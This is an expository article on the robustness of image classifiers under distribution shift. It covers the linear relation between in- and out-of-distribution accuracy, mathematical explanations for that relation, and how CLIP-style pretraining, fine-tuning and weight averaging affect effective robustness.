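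Taori and colleagues also trained networks on less data, using as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's images and, separately, 500, 250 and 125 of its categories. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They interpreted the result cautiously, because training on a random subset of ImageNet is a poor proxy for adding images from other sources. Still, the gains from a thousand times more data were so small that they expected robustness on real data to require new algorithmic ideas.

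### Three thousand models

By 2021 the line had appeared on ImageNet and on several rebuilt test sets, mostly for neural networks of similar design. To test how far it extended, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, counting models saved partway through training. They included both deep networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the training images most similar to it pixel by pixel.

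The R² computed for each shift is the share of the variation in probit-scaled out-of-distribution accuracy that a straight line accounts for. A value of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

| Shifted test | What changes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | Second rebuild of CIFAR-10, with different labelers | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 | Rebuild of ImageNet | 0.996 |
| CINIC-10 | Source of the images | 0.991 |
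| CIFAR-10 with fog | Synthetic corruption | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Years and world regions | 0.984 |
| Object poses | Background texture in computer-generated scenes | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Synthetic corruption | 0.44 |
| Tumour images | A new hospital | 0.40 |

The satellite result mattered because the shift came from a practical application. Models learned to recognise 62 kinds of land and building use in images from 2002 to 2013, then classified images from 2016 to 2018. The fit was about equally good for average accuracy and for accuracy in the worst region, usually Africa.

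In the experiments most relevant to scale, Miller and colleagues varied one factor at a time. On CIFAR-10, they changed network depth from 18 to 101 layers, tested networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. Each change altered accuracy substantially, but the models stayed on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy, with R² at about 0.99. A large network partway through its training was therefore as robust as a small, fully trained one with the same ID accuracy. The result was the same for satellite images, with training sets of 1,000 to about 77,000 images.

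The older methods fell on the same line, at lower accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier presumably has no working model of dogs or aeroplanes, yet at a given ID accuracy it lost as much accuracy on new data as a deep network did. The deep networks may have had such a model, but if so, it gave them no advantage on these tests beyond their higher accuracy.

An R² of 0.997 may overstate how closely the models follow the line, because they ranged from very poor to excellent and a wide range produces a high R² for almost any trend. Miller and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, conjecturing that any model with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or the satellite data would fall within one percentage point of the line.

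A classifier can easily score above the line without being useful. Suppose a program gives the PyramidNet's answer half the time and otherwise guesses among the ten categories. It would get about 54% of the old CIFAR-10 test right and 53% of the new one. If the drop of 0.45 on the probit scale holds at that level, its score on the new test is some 16 points above the line. Miller and colleagues knew of no model trained only on the reference data that beat these lines substantially without such a trick. Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the pattern, but not always.

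### Where the line broke

The tumour images are the most worrying exception. The classifier has to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains cancer. The training patches came from three hospitals, and the shifted test patches came from another hospital, which stains and scans tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. A developer with data from only the training hospitals could not have told which models would fail at the new one.

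When Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, R² was still 0.39, so random variation between training runs was not the main cause of the weak fit. Randomly altering the colours of the training patches, roughly as different stains would, considerably improved accuracy at the new hospital and raised R² to 0.77, or 0.95 with averaging. However, all of these models had high ID accuracy, so the fit covers a narrow range. As in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, several rules fit the training data, and randomising the colours eliminates some of the bad ones.

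Some of the spread in the tumour results may also come from the test set, whose 85,000 patches were taken from only ten slides. A model that does badly on one slide gets thousands of patches wrong together. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures of cats and aeroplanes, the fit became much worse.

Among synthetic corruptions, fog left the linear trend almost intact, while plain random noise weakened it greatly. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the CIFAR-10 images. Their simple mathematical model with Gaussian data predicts this increase.

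The wildlife results depend heavily on the ID test. For networks trained from scratch, the R² of 0.536 is hardly a precise trend, though the scores are noisy because many species had ten or fewer test photographs. The relationship was even weaker in an earlier version of the dataset. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, and that version split some bursts between the training set and the ID test. Models could score well on the ID test by recognising near-copies, which didn't help them with photographs from a camera in a new place. Later researchers found selections of data on which the line slopes downward.

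### Consequences for the brittleness prediction

Results from this period clearly fit the version of the prediction in which an accuracy gap persists. The best ImageNet classifier that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 scored 10.7 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. Even after the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, the average model lost three or four points.

The claim that the gap does not shrink held up less well, at least as worded. On CIFAR-10.1 the gap fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 with no change in the source of the training data. On ImageNetV2 it fell by less than two points between AlexNet and PNASNet, and given the corrected slope, it is unclear whether it fell at all. The later networks in these comparisons also had better designs as well as more layers. The experiments by Miller and colleagues better isolate the effect of size, and in them size alone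 only moved a network along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one.

Scaling up image classifiers on fixed data raised their OOD accuracy predictably but added no effective robustness. PNASNet classified 72% of ImageNetV2 correctly and AlexNet 44%, which is a large difference in practice. Larger networks were still less accurate on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones, and for nearly every natural shift where the linear trend held, the drop was what their ordinary accuracy predicted.

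The coverage version also predicts this, because adding images from the same source, like adding more of Marcus's even numbers, does not push a network toward a rule that also works elsewhere. But the experiments on fixed data could not test its other prediction, that robustness improves once the training data broaden. In 2020, the evidence on that point came mainly from the 30 models trained with extra data in Taori and colleagues' collection. Those models differed from one another in size, design and training method as well as in their data.

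## Mathematical explanations of the linear pattern

Older theory gave no reason to expect that thousands of classifiers would fall on one line. Its standard results are bounds of the form

|acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d

where d is a distance between the two data distributions. One such distance is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

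A bound like this limits only the size of the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. AlexNet lost 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, so d must be at least 0.125 there. PNASNet has 82.9% accuracy on the original test, so the bound allows it any ImageNetV2 score from 70.4% to 95.4%, or a wider range if d is larger. It scored 72.2%, close to the fitted line. Miller and colleagues point out that the bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when d is small, and then the two accuracies are nearly equal. In the experiments, OOD accuracy was highly predictable even though it was well below ID accuracy.

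### A model with two clouds of points

Miller and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that produces such a line. Each input is a d-dimensional vector belonging to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. One distribution is centred at μ and the other at −μ.

The distribution shift changes the clouds in three ways. It multiplies the mean μ by α and the noise σ by γ, and it moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ:

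μ′ = αμ + βΔ,  σ′ = γσ

The classifiers are linear. They multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results and answer +1 if the total is positive. For inputs of class +1, this total is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where θ is the list of weights. The probit of the accuracy is therefore the ratio of the two:

probit(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Substituting the shifted values gives

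probit(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this cosine is close to zero. The theorem makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − δ, the second term is no larger than

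(β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The deviation from the line thus shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

Suppose α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in the researchers' simulation. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. At 75% ID accuracy the prediction is 68.2%, and at 99% it is 94.8%. The simulation used 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.03. With these values the random term is typically around 0.05, which shifts OOD accuracy by a little over one percentage point at 90% ID accuracy. With 1,000 dimensions the term would be ten times larger, and classifiers with 90% ID accuracy would commonly have OOD accuracies anywhere from 65% to 92%, so the linear pattern would hardly be visible.

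Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also fell on the predicted line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The theorem matches real data less closely. Its line passes through 50% on both axes, so it multiplies probit accuracy by a constant. ImageNet classifiers lost between 0.31 and 0.36 on the probit scale at every accuracy from 35% to 83%, which is closer to subtracting a constant. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has a thousand categories and the theorem has two. The difficulty model of Recht and colleagues does subtract a constant, but they warn that it "should not be seen as the true explanation", and it is unclear what "difficulty" would be in a photograph. The Gaussian model, by contrast, describes actual data, so researchers can change the data and see when the line disappears.

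### Three ways to break the line

The theorem requires that the shift direction Δ be independent of the classifier, but an adversary who knows the weights can choose Δ to point against them. In the simulation's setting, a cosine of −0.03 between Δ and the weights (an angle of 92 degrees instead of 90) cuts the OOD accuracy of the 90% classifier from 81.5% to about 66%. This is one reason to keep adversarial tests separate from ordinary distribution shifts.

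The linear pattern can also fail if some coordinates are noisier than others before the shift. In a second simulation, Miller and colleagues gave ten of 500 coordinates a noise variance of 1/200 and the rest a variance of 1/2. Training favours classifiers that rely on the ten low-noise coordinates. If the shift then adds a variance of 1/8 to every coordinate, the noise variance grows 26-fold in those ten but only by a quarter in the rest. Of two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy, one that used only the low-noise coordinates would drop to 60% and one that used only the others would drop to 87%. Ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked well against this shift because it discourages classifiers from relying on a few coordinates.

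Photographs are uneven in a similar way, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Images therefore vary a lot in broad patches of light and dark and much less from one pixel to the next. This may be why the linear pattern on CIFAR-10 weakened so much (R² of 0.44) when the noise in every pixel was independent, and largely returned (R² of 0.93) when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

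That recovery is the best evidence for the theory, because Miller and colleagues ran the experiment to test the equations, and the result could have contradicted them. But the theory still can't predict which real shifts will produce a line. It does not explain why fog leaves the CIFAR-10 line almost intact, or why corruptions produce cleaner lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The linear pattern can also fail in other ways, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

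The third break matters most for the effects of broad pretraining. If a model has learned from data that contain information about Δ, its weights are no longer independent of the shift, and the cosine can be positive. A cosine of 0.03 would raise the 90% classifier from 81.5% to about 91% on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third source whose centre had also moved along Δ. OOD accuracy improved, ID accuracy got worse, and the models seemed to fall on a separate line for each amount of extra data.

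Real pretrained models left the line only some of the time. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different line from models trained on the wildlife photographs alone. On satellite images and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests, the same procedure raised accuracy on both the original and shifted tests but kept the models on the old line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with wildlife cameras in new places but are of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. When they applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning, the models left the line and came closer to equal accuracy on the original and rebuilt tests. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the reference data, but not all of it, because these models still did somewhat worse on the rebuilt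 test.

### Directions missing from the training data

In the Gaussian model, a classifier that approaches 100% accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data also approaches 100% on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, but this is not guaranteed in general. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) studies ridge-regularised linear models in which the OOD data can vary in directions absent from the training data. It proves that, in high dimensions, ID error determines OOD error regardless of training set size, label noise or regularisation strength.

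If no directions are missing from the training data, their formula is very close to a probit line. If some are missing, OOD error levels off above zero. For example, if training lacks an eighth of the directions in which the new data vary, as in one of their simulations, OOD error cannot fall below about 11.5%, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on familiar data. More examples from the same source do not help, because they never vary in the missing directions.

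Marcus's networks had this problem with the last binary digit, which was 0 in every training example. LeJeune and colleagues suggest that rebuilt datasets such as ImageNetV2 may have no missing directions, since their lines resemble the formula's simpler case. If so, these datasets test a milder shift than the one that worried Marcus.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes. They do not assume that the data are Gaussian or the classifiers linear. For any two models, they compute the share of images that the less accurate one gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, this share would be 12%. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, it was below 9% for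 every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

To see why this leads to a line, take three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose that each gets everything right that the weaker ones do. The test images then fall into groups:

- 60% that all three models classify correctly
- 10% that only the two better models classify correctly
- 10% that only the best model classifies correctly
- 20% that none of them does

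On a new test set, the weakest model's accuracy is the new size of the first group, and each better model's accuracy adds the new size of one more group. If the first group becomes 50% and the two 10% groups become 9% and 8%, the scores are 50%, 59% and 67%, which lie almost on a straight line. If the two groups instead become 40% and 0%, the scores are 50%, 90% and 90%, which are no longer close to a straight line.

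A second condition is therefore that the shift must not change the sizes of such groups too unevenly. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra found that no group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. Groups that all three models get right, or all get wrong, are exempt because a change in their size raises or lowers all three scores equally. Every model can therefore lose 12 points and stay on the line.

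Neither condition is enough by itself. Mania and Sra construct three models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes, and a shift within the limits measured on ImageNetV2. The middle model is 16.3 points off the line through the other two. If the models had been perfectly ordered, as in the example above, it could have been at most 5.5 points off.

The explanation also makes the probit scale look less special. A probit line fits the 66 models with an R² of 0.998, but two straight segments fitted to the plain percentages do nearly as well, at 0.997. Mania and Sra think the good probit fit may be partly luck. If so, a line on the probit scale is weak evidence that real images behave like Gaussian clouds.

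This account has two problems. Checking the second condition requires testing the models on the shifted data, and those tests already show whether the models form a line. And on CIFAR-10.1, where the line is just as precise, some rare groups grew so much that the formula guarantees very little. But *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives the general idea some further support. It reports that where accuracies are linearly related, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree follow a line with the same slope and intercept, and that both patterns fail on the tumour and wildlife images.

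Mania and Sra leave open whether the models are so similar because of shared training data, shared designs or something else. They guess that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, departs from the ImageNetV2 line because its mistakes differ from those of earlier models.

### What theory says about size

None of these explanations gives model size a separate role, and a larger model that gains ID accuracy moves along the line. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, analyse a case in which size can be varied directly. Their networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The networks predict a number instead of a category, so the researchers measure squared error.

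Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that once there are more hidden units than training examples, ID and OOD errors are linearly related as the network grows. For shifts that make the task harder, OOD error falls at least as much as ID error, so adding units never widens the gap between them. In the limit they study, these networks can learn only linear functions of their input. A robustness gap can therefore shrink with size even in a system without a working model of the world. They suggest that the benefit of size "may have a prosaic explanation" in the high dimension of the problem.

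A more recent result seems to promise much more. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their bound is

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

Here ρ is the size of the shift, d the dimension of the inputs, N the number of examples and m the width of an attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the prompt. The largest shift that keeps the increase in error within a fixed limit would grow as √m, so a model with heads four times as wide could withstand twice the shift.

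The assumptions are restrictive. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in real language models. Every task is a linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Pretraining has reached its optimum, where the model makes exactly the same predictions as ridge regression on the examples in the prompt. The shift is the worst one within a given Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

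The role of m does not follow from these assumptions. The ridge regression formula does not contain m, so two models with different head widths that both meet the assumption make identical predictions, and neither can withstand a larger shift than the other. Zhang and colleagues introduce the factor √(d/m) through what they call "scaling assumptions", but the bound in the lemma they cite for it does not contain m. They also formalised their results in the proof checker Lean, but the formal proof takes several of the underlying results as axioms, so it does not verify them.

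Their experiments on real language models are only loosely related to the theorem. They flipped the labels on some of the examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 44% to 51% to 59% as models in the Qwen2.5 family grew from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, then fell to 47% at 7 billion. The three larger models have the same head width. A model that still answers correctly when most of the labels are wrong must be using something besides the examples, presumably what it learned in pretraining. Neither the theorem nor the experiments therefore give much reason to expect larger models to tolerate shifts better.

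### The line and understanding

The Gaussian theorem requires only that a classifier's weights be independent of the shift, and Mania and Sra require only that models make similar mistakes. Neither result depends on how a model arrives at its answers. Since even a linear classifier follows the line, a deep network's position on it is not evidence for or against understanding.

Leaving the line is more informative but still ambiguous. In the Gaussian model, pretraining lifts a classifier off the line by giving it information about Δ, which is a mathematical form of the coverage version of the brittleness prediction. That information could come from near-copies of the test images, or it could be a general lesson, such as that an animal stays the same animal when the camera moves. Either would give a positive cosine in the equation. If Miller and colleagues are right about camera angles, the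 wildlife models benefited from a fairly general lesson, and a critic who counts that as mere coverage has conceded that coverage can include general learning.

Examining the trained models has not resolved the ambiguity. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) measured several properties of robust and ordinary classifiers, including how abruptly their answers change as one image is gradually blended into another. Some of these measures explained the robustness of models derived from CLIP much better than ID accuracy did, but none was consistently the best predictor across models and shifts.

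## Broadly pretrained image-text models under distribution shift

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image-text model that scored far above the usual line on several natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had found no training method that did this consistently. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, describe zero-shot CLIP as the first model to do so. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, design and training task, so its results did not show why it scored above the line.

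### How CLIP learns and classifies

An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from images that people have labeled. CLIP learns from about 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It consists of two networks, an image encoder g and a text encoder h, which each turn their input into a vector of length 1. It is trained to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text belongs to a given image, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model.

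Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, explain this kind of training with a table of similarities. For a batch of images x₁, x₂, … and their captions s₁, s₂, …, the entry for image i and caption j is

A_ij = g(x_i) · h(s_j) / τ

where τ is a small number called the temperature. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(A_ii) / Σ_j exp(A_ij) )

The first loss is small when the image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of the other captions. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

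The trained model can classify images without further training. To tell dogs from cats, a user encodes the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one closer to the image. If the similarities are 0.28 and 0.22 and τ is 1/64, the model gives "dog" a probability of about 98%. For ImageNet, the user writes a thousand such captions.

This is called zero-shot use because the model has not trained on ImageNet's labeled examples, though it may still have seen the categories in training. Pham and colleagues point out that a web picture of a golden retriever may come from a file called "my_golden_retriever.jpg", in which case the model has in effect trained on a labeled example. They therefore prefer the term "zero-shot transfer".

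### CLIP and an ordinary classifier of equal accuracy

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, so ImageNet accuracy can't explain any difference between them on a shifted test.

| Test | What changes | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
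| ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt test set | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual scenes and poses | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy, compared with 12 for the ResNet-101. This advantage is much larger than the roughly 2 points that extra data brought in Taori and colleagues' collection. It is hard to say how much of CLIP's drop is brittleness, because the selection bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2 accounts for more points than CLIP lost.

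The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative, because a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, CLIP had a small advantage because it could use the dataset's own category names. With ImageNet's names, it scored about 2 points lower. On one set of video frames, using the dataset's own names raised CLIP's accuracy by 27 points. Part of the apparent brittleness on that test came from a poor match between ImageNet's categories and the dataset's. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no category for "person", for example, so researchers have to count answers such as "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person".

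In the table, CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 76.2% on ImageNet, but this does not show that it is better at paintings than at photographs. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of ImageNet's thousand categories, so there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. OpenAI's researchers allowed for this by comparing accuracy on each shifted test with ImageNet accuracy on the same categories. Averaged over seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the robustness gap by up to 75%.

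Copies of test images in CLIP's training data do not explain the gain. OpenAI's researchers searched the data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. ObjectNet's images did not exist when OpenAI collected the data. But the web has many paintings and sketches of objects such as bananas, and CLIP may have learned from those. Later researchers therefore varied the pretraining data, and others built LAION-C, a test made of distortions that should be rare on the web. CLIP can also use any shortcut that works both on the web and in the test, and researchers have found some by testing it on images with unusual backgrounds.

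### Larger models and more pairs

Google soon built larger models of the same kind. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) introduced ALIGN, which was trained on about 1.7 billion image-text pairs with very little filtering. Pham and colleagues' model BASIC was trained on 6.6 billion pairs and has 3 billion weights, nearly four times as many as the largest CLIP or ALIGN model. LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, contributed to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* gives results for the H/14 model and the larger G/14. The scores below for the two weaker CLIP models come from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023).

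ImageNetV2 and ImageNet Sketch both use all thousand categories, so their gaps are easier to interpret than those on ImageNet-R. The effective robustness in the table is calculated from a line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers:

logit(acc_V2) = 0.92 · logit(acc_ImageNet) − 0.49

| Zero-shot model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | ImageNet Sketch | Gap on Sketch (points) |
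|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, weakest of three | 63.4% | 55.9% | 5.5 | 42.3% | 21.1 |
| CLIP, middle | 68.3% | 61.9% | 6.5 | 48.3% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, best | 76.2% | 70.1% | 5.9 | 60.2% | 16.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4% | 70.1% | 5.7 | 64.8% | 11.6 |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 78.0% | 70.8% | 4.5 | 66.6% | 11.4 |
| OpenCLIP G/14 | 80.1% | 73.6% | 4.7 | 68.9% | 11.2 |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 80.6% | 4.4 | 76.1% | 9.6 |

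On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose by almost 25 points from the weakest model to BASIC, but effective robustness fell slightly in points, mostly because there is less room above the line at high accuracy. On the logit scale, BASIC and the best CLIP model lie the same distance above the line, about 0.26. Image-text models thus seem to follow their own line above the old one, with larger models farther along it. Wortsman and colleagues also describe zero-shot models as following a separate trend, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds OpenAI's models well above the old line on average across five shifts.

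The Sketch results contradict the version of the brittleness prediction in which the gap does not shrink. The gap fell from 21 points to under 10 as the models and their training data grew. Relative error shows less progress. It was about 1.6 for the weakest CLIP model and 1.7 for BASIC, though both are far below the ResNet-101's 3.1.

Effective robustness did increase in one comparison. ALIGN and the best CLIP model had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet and identical accuracy on ImageNetV2, but ALIGN scored 4.6 points higher on sketches and 3.3 points higher on ImageNet-R. It scored 1.4 points lower on ImageNet-A. ALIGN was trained on four times as many image-text pairs, taken from a different collection, and used a different image encoder, so one can't tell which of these differences helped with drawings.

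BASIC scored 85.7% on ImageNet but lost 5 points on ImageNetV2 and nearly 10 on sketches. Pham and colleagues describe its 84.3% average on the shifted tests as "only a small drop", but that average understates the loss because it includes ImageNet itself, according to their table, and is raised by the easier 200-category tests.

ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor guide to robustness, even among models of this type. Of the two open models, G/14 scored 69.3% on ImageNet-A, 10 points more than H/14, but it gained only 2 points on ImageNet. OpenAI's best model scored 77% on ImageNet-A, despite being less accurate than both on ImageNet. Image resolution may explain part of its lead, since it uses images 336 pixels wide and LAION tested the open models at 224.

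By 2023 some of the tests had become too easy to show much about the effect of model size. *Zero-Shot Transfer Image Classification on ImageNet-R*, a community leaderboard, lists a model built on Google's ViT-22B (22 billion parameters) at 96.0% and BASIC, with about a seventh as many parameters, at 95.7%. The 0.3-point difference could mean that extra size has stopped helping, or only that the images models still get wrong are ambiguous or mislabeled.

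### Where broad pretraining helped little

OpenAI's examples of CLIP's failures fit the coverage version of the prediction. CLIP reads printed text in pictures fairly well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributed this to poor generalization to images that CLIP's pretraining data did not cover. Much simpler models do better after training on MNIST. CLIP was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects or judging how far away the nearest car is.

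CLIP also does badly on specialised photographs. Wortsman and colleagues report that it started below 30% accuracy on both the satellite images and the wildlife photographs that Miller and colleagues had used. A small robustness gap would mean little at such low accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also found mixed results from pretraining on ImageNet. Fine-tuned models departed from the earlier linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on wildlife camera images, but not on satellite images. On the wildlife images, the trend also depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. On the tumour images, ImageNet pretraining did not make accuracy at a new hospital more predictable.

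Two CLIP models, also tested on CIFAR-10.2 without fine-tuning, were only slightly above the line and lower than ImageNet classifiers that had also had no training on CIFAR-10. CLIP's training set is more than 300 times as large as ImageNet's, which has 1.28 million images, so more data from more sources did not bring more effective robustness on this test.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares CLIP models with standard ImageNet models on a wider set of robustness tests. It confirms CLIP's advantage on natural shifts but finds that CLIP generally does no better on the other tests. OpenAI's claim was about natural shifts, so the two results are compatible, but they are a reason to name the shift when calling CLIP "robust".

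### Fine-tuning removes much of the gain

OpenAI explained the robustness of zero-shot models by comparing a model trained on ImageNet to a student who has studied only past exams, and whose score on the next exam therefore overstates what they know. Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score is more representative of its ability.

To test this, the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping the image encoder fixed and training a new final layer on ImageNet's labeled images, a procedure called a *linear probe*. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. The one clear gain among them was 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose builders had followed ImageNet's data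 collection procedure.

This pattern fits the exam comparison, though the researchers could not say confidently whether the new layer was exploiting spurious correlations. They also trained on less data, using from 1 to 128 labeled images per category. With 16 per category, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

High accuracy alone does not eliminate effective robustness. Without fine-tuning, BASIC scored 85.7% on ImageNet and 80.6% on ImageNetV2. CLIP with its ImageNet-trained layer scored 85.4% and 75.9%, almost exactly on the old trend line.

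Andreassen and colleagues took Google classifiers pretrained on up to 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then faded. By the end, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

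The peak was higher for larger networks and for networks with larger and more varied pretraining data. When networks were trained on a single dataset, by contrast, extra size only moved them along the line. Size may therefore help a network benefit more from broad data, although ordinary fine-tuning removes much of that benefit.

Training on captions is not essential for effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues took a pretrained classifier that had never learned from text, matched its categories to ImageNet's by hand, and used it without fine-tuning. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same as CLIP's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

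Andreassen and colleagues also tested Mania and Sra's hypothesis that CLIP departs from the line because it makes different mistakes from other models. Every ordinary classifier in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% or so of ImageNet's test images. The best pretrained classifier, with fine-tuning stopped when its effective robustness peaked, got 237 of these images right, or about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 categories, and Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern in them. After complete fine-tuning, the pretrained classifier's mistakes again resembled those of the ordinary classifiers.

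Forgetting the original task does not fully explain why fine-tuning reduces effective robustness. When the researchers fine-tuned a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the old categories did not help either, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

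The damage also depends on the kind of data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning on images in six styles, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings, and tests the resulting models on other styles. Full fine-tuning gave the highest out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, at 73%, and linear probes the lowest, at 61%. With CLIP on ImageNet, the order was reversed. One possible reason is that CLIP already handled ImageNet's categories well, so fine-tuning could do more damage. Features learned mostly from photographs may need more adjustment to be useful for infographics.

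### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover some of the lost robustness, which they call WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a zero-shot model as usual and then average each of its weights with the original value:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned

With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. They recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running the original model.

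| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 60.9% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 75.8% | 58.7% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned | 86.8% | 79.5% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

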